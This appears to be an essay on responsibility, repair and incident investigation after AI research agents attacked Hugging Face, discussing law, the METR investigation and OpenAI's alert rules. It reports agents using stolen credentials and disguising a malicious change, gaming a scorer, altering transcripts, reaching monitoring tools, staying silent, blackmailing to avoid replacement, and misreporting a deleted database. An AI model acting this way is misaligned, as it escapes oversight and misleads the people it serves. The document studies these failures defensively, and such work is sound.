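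Storrs-Fox argues that we may not be able to set the AI agents aside and blame the human staff as a group, because the humans may not form an agent of their own. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, don't form an agent, because they have no goals or decisions apart from everyone else's. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents wouldn't change that.

This is a good reply, but under the theory, a developer seems to benefit from removing people from its decisions. During the attack on Hugging Face, no human could apply moral judgement to the agents' actions. On Storrs-Fox's account, OpenAI might therefore not be to blame for the attack as its own action. It could still be to blame for starting the tests without a monitor, because people made that decision. Courts and regulators should treat the choice to leave people out as an action in its own right.

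In 2021, List thought there was still a large gap between pursuing goals and moral agency. It is now harder to judge whether an AI agent understands morality. Some of the July agents called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part, but another agent with similar doubts resumed after a stranger on the message board told it to. An agent that can state a moral objection but drops it when told to meets only part of List's condition.

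*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that even a robot with every capacity for moral agency would not be responsible, because its history would deprive it of the necessary autonomy. This fits the research model that led the attack, whose training had rewarded it for breaking out of its exercises. But upbringing also shapes people's values, so an argument from history alone may rule out human responsibility too. One difference is that a developer runs thousands of trials to select the behaviour it wants, which parents don't usually do.

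For now, it is safer to treat an AI agent as a means of performing a duty. The agent can have a role in the company's procedures, such as casting one of the three votes on whether to halt a test, without bearing any of the duty. If it misses a warning, the developer can retrain or replace it, but the hosting firm can't demand an explanation or money from it. Calling the agent a member of the team wouldn't give the firm any more recourse, and might let the human staff shift blame onto the agent.

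The law already recognizes non-delegable duties, which a person or company can have someone else perform but remains liable for if the work goes wrong. In *Maloney v. Rath*, a 1968 California case, a driver paid a mechanic to overhaul her brakes. The mechanic did the job badly, the brakes failed, and she hit another car. She had no reason to suspect a problem, but the state's supreme court held her liable because drivers cannot pass on the duty to keep their brakes in order. She could still try to recover the money from the mechanic.

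English courts apply a similar rule to people in someone else's care. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that a council could be liable for the negligence of contractors who ran a school swimming lesson in which a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury. This rule wouldn't help a company whose server an agent breaks into, because the company is not in the developer's care. Legislators would have to create a duty to keep agents contained. Laws on reporting AI incidents already place a similar duty on the developer, which must report an incident regardless of whether an employee, a law firm or an AI agent writes the report.

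Both cases involved a contractor who could be negligent. The California court refused to hold drivers liable for every brake failure, so the driver would not have been liable if the mechanic had also been careful. An AI agent cannot be negligent in law. If a developer asked one to check a sandbox and it missed an obvious hole, a court following the same rule might find no negligence to hold the developer liable for.

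List reports a possible solution suggested by one of the paper's reviewers. Negligence law judges conduct by an external standard, so a court could find an AI agent's conduct unreasonable without treating the agent as a moral being. In the sandbox case, the developer would pay damages if the court decided that a human contractor who did a check of that quality would have been careless.

### What has to survive

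When their staff change, companies keep duties much better than they keep knowledge. A developer still owes a debt after everyone who signed the contract has left, because the company is still the same legal person. In the invented case, the agent could reach the hosting firm only because nobody remembered the access left over from a project two years earlier. The company still had a duty to cancel that access, but no employee knew to do it.

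AI models can disappear from a team faster than staff. After the July intrusion, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that had led the attack. If that model had held its own share of the team's duty, it could no longer fulfil that share. Because it was only a tool, OpenAI still owes Hugging Face as much as before. Unlike deletion, quarantine lets investigators run the model again if they need to find out why it behaved as it did.

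A developer that locks away one model still has a duty to prevent a repetition. OpenAI reports that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The company has since changed how it trains and monitors its other models. Information about what a model agreed to also won't pass automatically to its replacement. If an agent tells the hosting firm that it will delete all copies of the customers' orders, and the developer replaces the model that night, someone must already have recorded the promise.

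A duty is harder to maintain through a sale, which can separate responsibility for past harm from the power to prevent more. Suppose a chatbot company goes bankrupt while families are suing it over the deaths of children who used its service, and another company buys the service. American bankruptcy courts can approve sales free of most claims against the seller, whose creditors then share the proceeds. The families' claims could therefore stay with a company that no longer runs the service, while the buyer gains the power to make it safer.

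The records may also be split, with the buyer taking over adult users' data but not children's. This would protect the children's privacy, but the families' lawyers may need some of those records, so someone other than the buyer would have to preserve them.

The General Motors bankruptcy shows that some duties can survive a sale and still go unmet for years. In 2009, the company sold its main business to a new company with the same name and many of the same staff. The court order freed the new company from most claims about older cars, but it had agreed to carry out recalls of those cars under federal law. Some of its employees knew about problems with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving, yet the company did not begin recalling the affected cars until 2014. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that the sale could not block many of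 the resulting claims, because the old company had failed to notify car owners of a defect that it knew or should have known about.

The new General Motors had the duty, the money and employees who knew about the defect, but for years nobody made sure that it recalled the cars. A remedial duty therefore needs to belong to a particular job, whose holder has to see it through and hand it to a successor. Assigning it to "the safety team" is too vague if a reorganisation can abolish the team. A board committee is more durable. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, oversaw the company's review of the intrusion. But a committee that meets occasionally still needs an employee to notice when a promised repair is late.

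The owner needs records of what happened, what the company promised and what remains to be done, written so that someone who wasn't there can understand them. A new engineer couldn't tell from a chat message like "fixed the store, all good" whether anyone had dealt with the agents' habit of cooperating.

The money to compensate victims also has to last, and a company can run out of it before they have finished claiming. A developer could buy insurance or put money in a trust that its other creditors can't reach. Regulators could require this before a developer tests dangerous models, much as some governments make mining companies set aside money to clean up a site. The requirement would be hardest on small developers, but they are also the most likely to go bankrupt after a serious accident.

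Finally, the owner needs the authority to act, even when colleagues want to move on. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That authority has to belong to the job rather than to a trusted individual. Otherwise, when that person leaves, the next one on call may know that a test should stop but have to find someone else who is allowed to stop it.

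## Can AI agents investigate, repair and report?

An AI developer has to repair the harm it causes, but it can use AI agents to do much of the work. Sometimes it has little choice, because an incident involving hundreds of agents leaves more records than people can read. How far it should trust the agents depends on the job. They are good at fixing well-defined software flaws. They are useful but unreliable as investigators, and their record is worst at reporting.

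### Why no agent told a human

Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts, about 1,300, for agents that had alerted a human to the hacking or cheating, or had thought about doing so. The search returned ten cases, some of them false hits. Three to six agents had briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

The count is rough because it comes from a search by GPT-5.6 Sol, which missed several cases in a similar search for another kind of misconduct. Even if it missed nine out of ten cases here, fewer than 5% of the agents would have considered telling anyone.

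Sol also summarised why the agents stayed silent, so these explanations are less certain than the agents' own words. One agent considered whether to report some exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. Another recognised the results of a serious breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." A third saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it sent the call to the attackers by posting it on the message board.

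The agent that wrote "No user" was partly right, because an agent in an automated test may run for days without anyone reading what it writes, whereas one in a product usually has a person to answer to. A conscientious employee would still have looked for a way to reach someone, and none of these agents did. But a company normally tells its employees whom to call, and a developer can do the same for its agents.

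### When models do raise concerns

Experiments from 2025 suggest that whether an agent reports misconduct depends heavily on its instructions and the channels open to it. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues gave agents ordinary office tasks that contained staged evidence of misconduct, and recorded whether the agents contacted outsiders, such as regulators, without being asked. The rate varied widely between model families. It rose when the instructions encouraged the agent to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or the agent had a detailed workflow to follow. The July agents had very hard tasks and strict instructions about method, so their silence fits this pattern.

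Francesca Gomez tested a reporting channel in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In an earlier Anthropic experiment, models working as a company's email assistant had sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Gomez gave ten models in that situation an address for urgent concerns, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review. The average blackmail rate fell from 38.7% to 1.2%. The experiment measured misconduct in an invented story, so it can't show how often agents would report other agents. Still, a channel like this costs little, so developers have little reason not to provide one.

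A developer can also ask agents directly whether they misbehaved. OpenAI researchers trained a model to write a confession after each answer, and rewarded the confession only for honesty (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*). In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model misbehaved and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Confessions would suit an automated test with no user, but a confession at the end of a three-day run comes too late to prevent an attack, so the developer would have to ask every hour or so.

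Models can also report too readily. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators and journalists about apparent wrongdoing by its user's company when it had access to email and was told to act boldly. That October, Anthropic tested many models with an automated tool called Petri and found that some tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea.

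Even a low rate of false alarms produces many false reports when a developer runs many agents. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agents a day, and ten of them come across serious misconduct. If the agents report nine of the ten cases but also raise a false alarm in one of every 1,000 ordinary runs, staff will receive about 109 reports a day, of which nine are real. A small team could check them all, but a regulator receiving that many from every developer could not. Some of the false reports would also accuse people by name.

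Agents should report to a staffed channel inside the company, and people should decide whether to tell anyone outside. But managers can ignore the reports, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did with two employees' warnings, so an auditor should be able to read the channel's records, including the reports that staff dismissed.

### How METR used AI to investigate AI

The investigation of the July attack is the best public example of agents doing this kind of work. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use.

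The investigators needed the models because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take one person more than two working weeks to read. The investigators also had over 70,000 messages and files from the board.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. At first its safety filters for hacking interfered with the investigation, so OpenAI removed them. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that the investigators did not always notice quickly. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

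Sol also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it read about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. Sol's summary didn't make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to check, it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The July agents had made the same mistake of treating the board as an authority.

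Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. They also said they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without Sol.

A sensible division of labour is for agents to find leads and people to read the original passages behind every important conclusion. Another company's model could check the agents' work, since it is less likely to miss the same things. Developers may not want to send secret transcripts to a competitor's servers, but they could run an openly available model on their own.

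The investigators were better at finding out what they were missing. During the second visit, they took 15 messages about the attack and searched the transcripts OpenAI had provided for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity, so it supplied a much larger set. The investigators then sampled 100 messages and identified the likely author of 99. With the larger set, they also found that agents had altered small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts.

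They had sent their first draft to OpenAI on 1 August, before any of this. If they had stopped there, the published report would have been based on less than a third of the evidence. Any outside investigator should run the same check before publishing.

### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. METR kept the right to describe the terms and to state whether OpenAI had cut anything important. METR stated that OpenAI had not, except where the report notes it.

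Several readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong objected to these terms. One called the effort "way too small of an investigation team and way too narrowly scoped". The investigators could not examine how agents later took over parts of OpenAI's own systems, or run the research model behind most of the attack. Another reader argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. A third thought the investigators should have withdrawn once they learned that agents had cooperated before the main period they studied.

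METR anticipated part of this criticism. In the report, the investigators admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice and sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the research model either.

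The critics are right that the investigators were not independent in the usual sense, since an accident investigator does not normally let the company under investigation choose the dates. But withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account, and the investigators' work changed what people believed. In Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the columnist says he had assumed until then that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, when most of them were trying to learn how to fool its scorer. He also points out that OpenAI did not have to make so much public.

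Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to any information, and gave it until 24 September to answer, according to Capitol Releases (2026). METR's report already provides part of the answer by describing the limits on scope and marking many of the redactions, most of which OpenAI made to protect intellectual property.

### What agents can repair

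AI agents have had some of their best results in fixing known kinds of software flaws. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated security systems. Seven teams' systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together they found 54 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Two months later, Google DeepMind reported that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to public software projects in six months, and that people had reviewed every fix before submitting it.

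Diagnosing a fault in a running system is harder, because the failure may appear far from its cause. *ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on simulated outages like those that on-call engineers handle, and the agents resolved fewer than one in seven. That result is from early 2025, and today's models would almost certainly do much better.

Passing a test doesn't prove that a repair is right. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang et al., 2025) re-examined agents' patches for real bugs and found that 7.8% of those a popular benchmark had counted as correct failed the software developers' own full set of tests. A repair agent that aims only to pass tests has the same incentive as the July agents, which spent days trying to satisfy a scorer without doing the task.

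An agent may also be wrong about what can be repaired. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If the agent in the invented case told the hosting firm that its customers' orders were permanently lost, somebody would need to check the backups before believing it.

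Deciding what to repair is harder still. OpenAI's staff patched the package store in early July but did not change the agents' habit of looking for flaws, and an agent told to secure the store would probably have done the same. The right fix depends on why the model misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that a bad action can have a harmless explanation. A simple filter may stop a model that made a mistake, but a model deliberately evading its controls will find a way around the filter.

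OpenAI now plans to use its own models to test its research systems regularly for security holes. This is a good use of the models because they can check far more often than people can. But a model that behaves as the July agents did might not report every hole it finds. Human testers, or a different model, should sometimes plant a hole to see whether the model reports it.

### OpenAI's new rules for alerts

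OpenAI's plan begins with monitoring programs that read agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and staff then have another 30 minutes to either show that the alert is false or pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system to shut down a test if nobody answers the page quickly.

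If everything works, a dangerous run should stop within about an hour of being flagged. On 19 July, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. An hour would have been fast enough on 11 July. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 that day but did not run their own commands there until 16:07.

The burden of proof matters more than the speed, because on 27 June the on-call staff knew the alert was real and still let the run continue. Under the new rule, a real alert about severe misconduct should lead to a pause even if the staff consider it harmless.

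However, OpenAI describes this rule as part of its monitoring of agents' reasoning, whereas the June alert came from a network security tool. The company is separately writing a list of triggers that will also cover security signals. The planned triggers include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Responders had seen both by 27 June. Until OpenAI finishes the list, it is unclear whether an alert like the one in June would lead to a pause.

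The rules also depend on the monitors working. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. In July, agents obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's monitoring tools. An automatic shutdown has to run on systems that the agents cannot reach, because otherwise they could switch it off.

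### Who should take each step?

OpenAI's promised rules on stopping and restarting runs will also set out who can isolate systems and notify the people affected. The company's August report lists these decisions but doesn't say which roles will make them. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the work. An AI agent can act alone when a mistake is easy to undo and delay is dangerous. A person should approve steps that could destroy data or interrupt other people's work, and a named person should sign anything the company will be held accountable for.

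| Step | Who may take it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a test and save its current state | Machine alone | Staff can resume the test if the alert was false |
| Cancel passwords that the developer gave its agents | Machine alone | Staff can issue new ones |
| Copy the logs to storage that agents cannot change | Machine alone | Evidence may disappear while people discuss what to do |
| Search and summarise the logs | Machine alone, but a person checks the findings | The reading model may excuse or miss misconduct |
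| Shut down a service that other teams use | A person approves | It may interrupt unrelated work |
| Install a fix or restore a database | A person approves | A bad repair can destroy data or evidence |
| Tell the victim | A named person signs | The victim needs someone who can answer questions and make promises |
| Report to an authority | A named person signs | The company is liable for errors and omissions |
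| Restart the test | A named person signs | Someone has to confirm that staff understand what went wrong |
| Close the investigation | A named person signs | Otherwise unfinished repairs may have no owner |

The first row is about tests. Pausing an agent that schedules ambulances could do more harm than letting it run, so a product like that needs a safe fallback before anyone lets a machine switch it off.

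Telling the victim is the hardest step to assign to either an agent or a person. An agent could draft a message within a minute, and the hosting firm would want it immediately. But a wrong message could send the firm looking for a break-in that never happened, or lead it to restore a backup while the agent was still logged in. A person should therefore sign the message unless it reports a narrow fact that a machine can check. The code-hosting service GitHub, for instance, automatically tells many companies when one of their customers' access keys appears in public code. A developer could do the same when its agents find another company's exposed passwords. For all other messages, the person who signs needs a deputy on duty at night and should send a short warning before all the facts are known.

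A signature does little to ensure that a report is complete if the signer hasn't read it. Even people who know the facts can approve an incomplete report. At Cruise, lawyers who knew that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian approved a report that left this out. An agent could help by comparing a draft report with the company's records and listing every serious fact the draft omits. The signer would then have to add each fact or write down why not. Agents are good at searching large sets of records, and the judgement would stay with a person who can be asked about it later.

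### Making investigations routine

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one. Developers would log every case where agents seriously violate people's intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

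METR wants investigators to establish what motivated the agents, whether particular training runs taught them the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. To do this, investigators would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts, search the training data for similar incidents and run the models themselves. They might also retrain a model without some of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

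The July investigation met only some of these conditions. The investigators had interviews and, eventually, a nearly complete set of transcripts. They did not have the research model, and their terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training and OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI's explanation of the cause may well be right, but nobody outside the company has tested it. Outsiders could still test it, because OpenAI has kept the quarantined model.

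Cost is a weak objection to deep investigations. If investigating each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI has acknowledged took $400,000 of model use, the total would be $32 million. Most were probably much smaller than the July attack, and METR wants deep investigations only of the most serious.

A stronger objection is that a company can refuse to admit outside investigators. METR's investigators had reason to be tactful because OpenAI had invited them in, and another developer might read the critics' comments and decide to invite nobody. A legal duty to admit investigators would remove this problem. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, can demand evidence from a company and writes its own conclusions. A similar body for AI would need staff who can read training data, and it would have to protect trade secrets and details of unfixed flaws. It could hire groups such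 as METR to do some of the work.

The investigators should also be able to choose which dates they examine. For the Hugging Face attack, they would probably have chosen the period from May, when agents left their first notes in the package store, to 20 July, when OpenAI staff connected the attack to their own tests.
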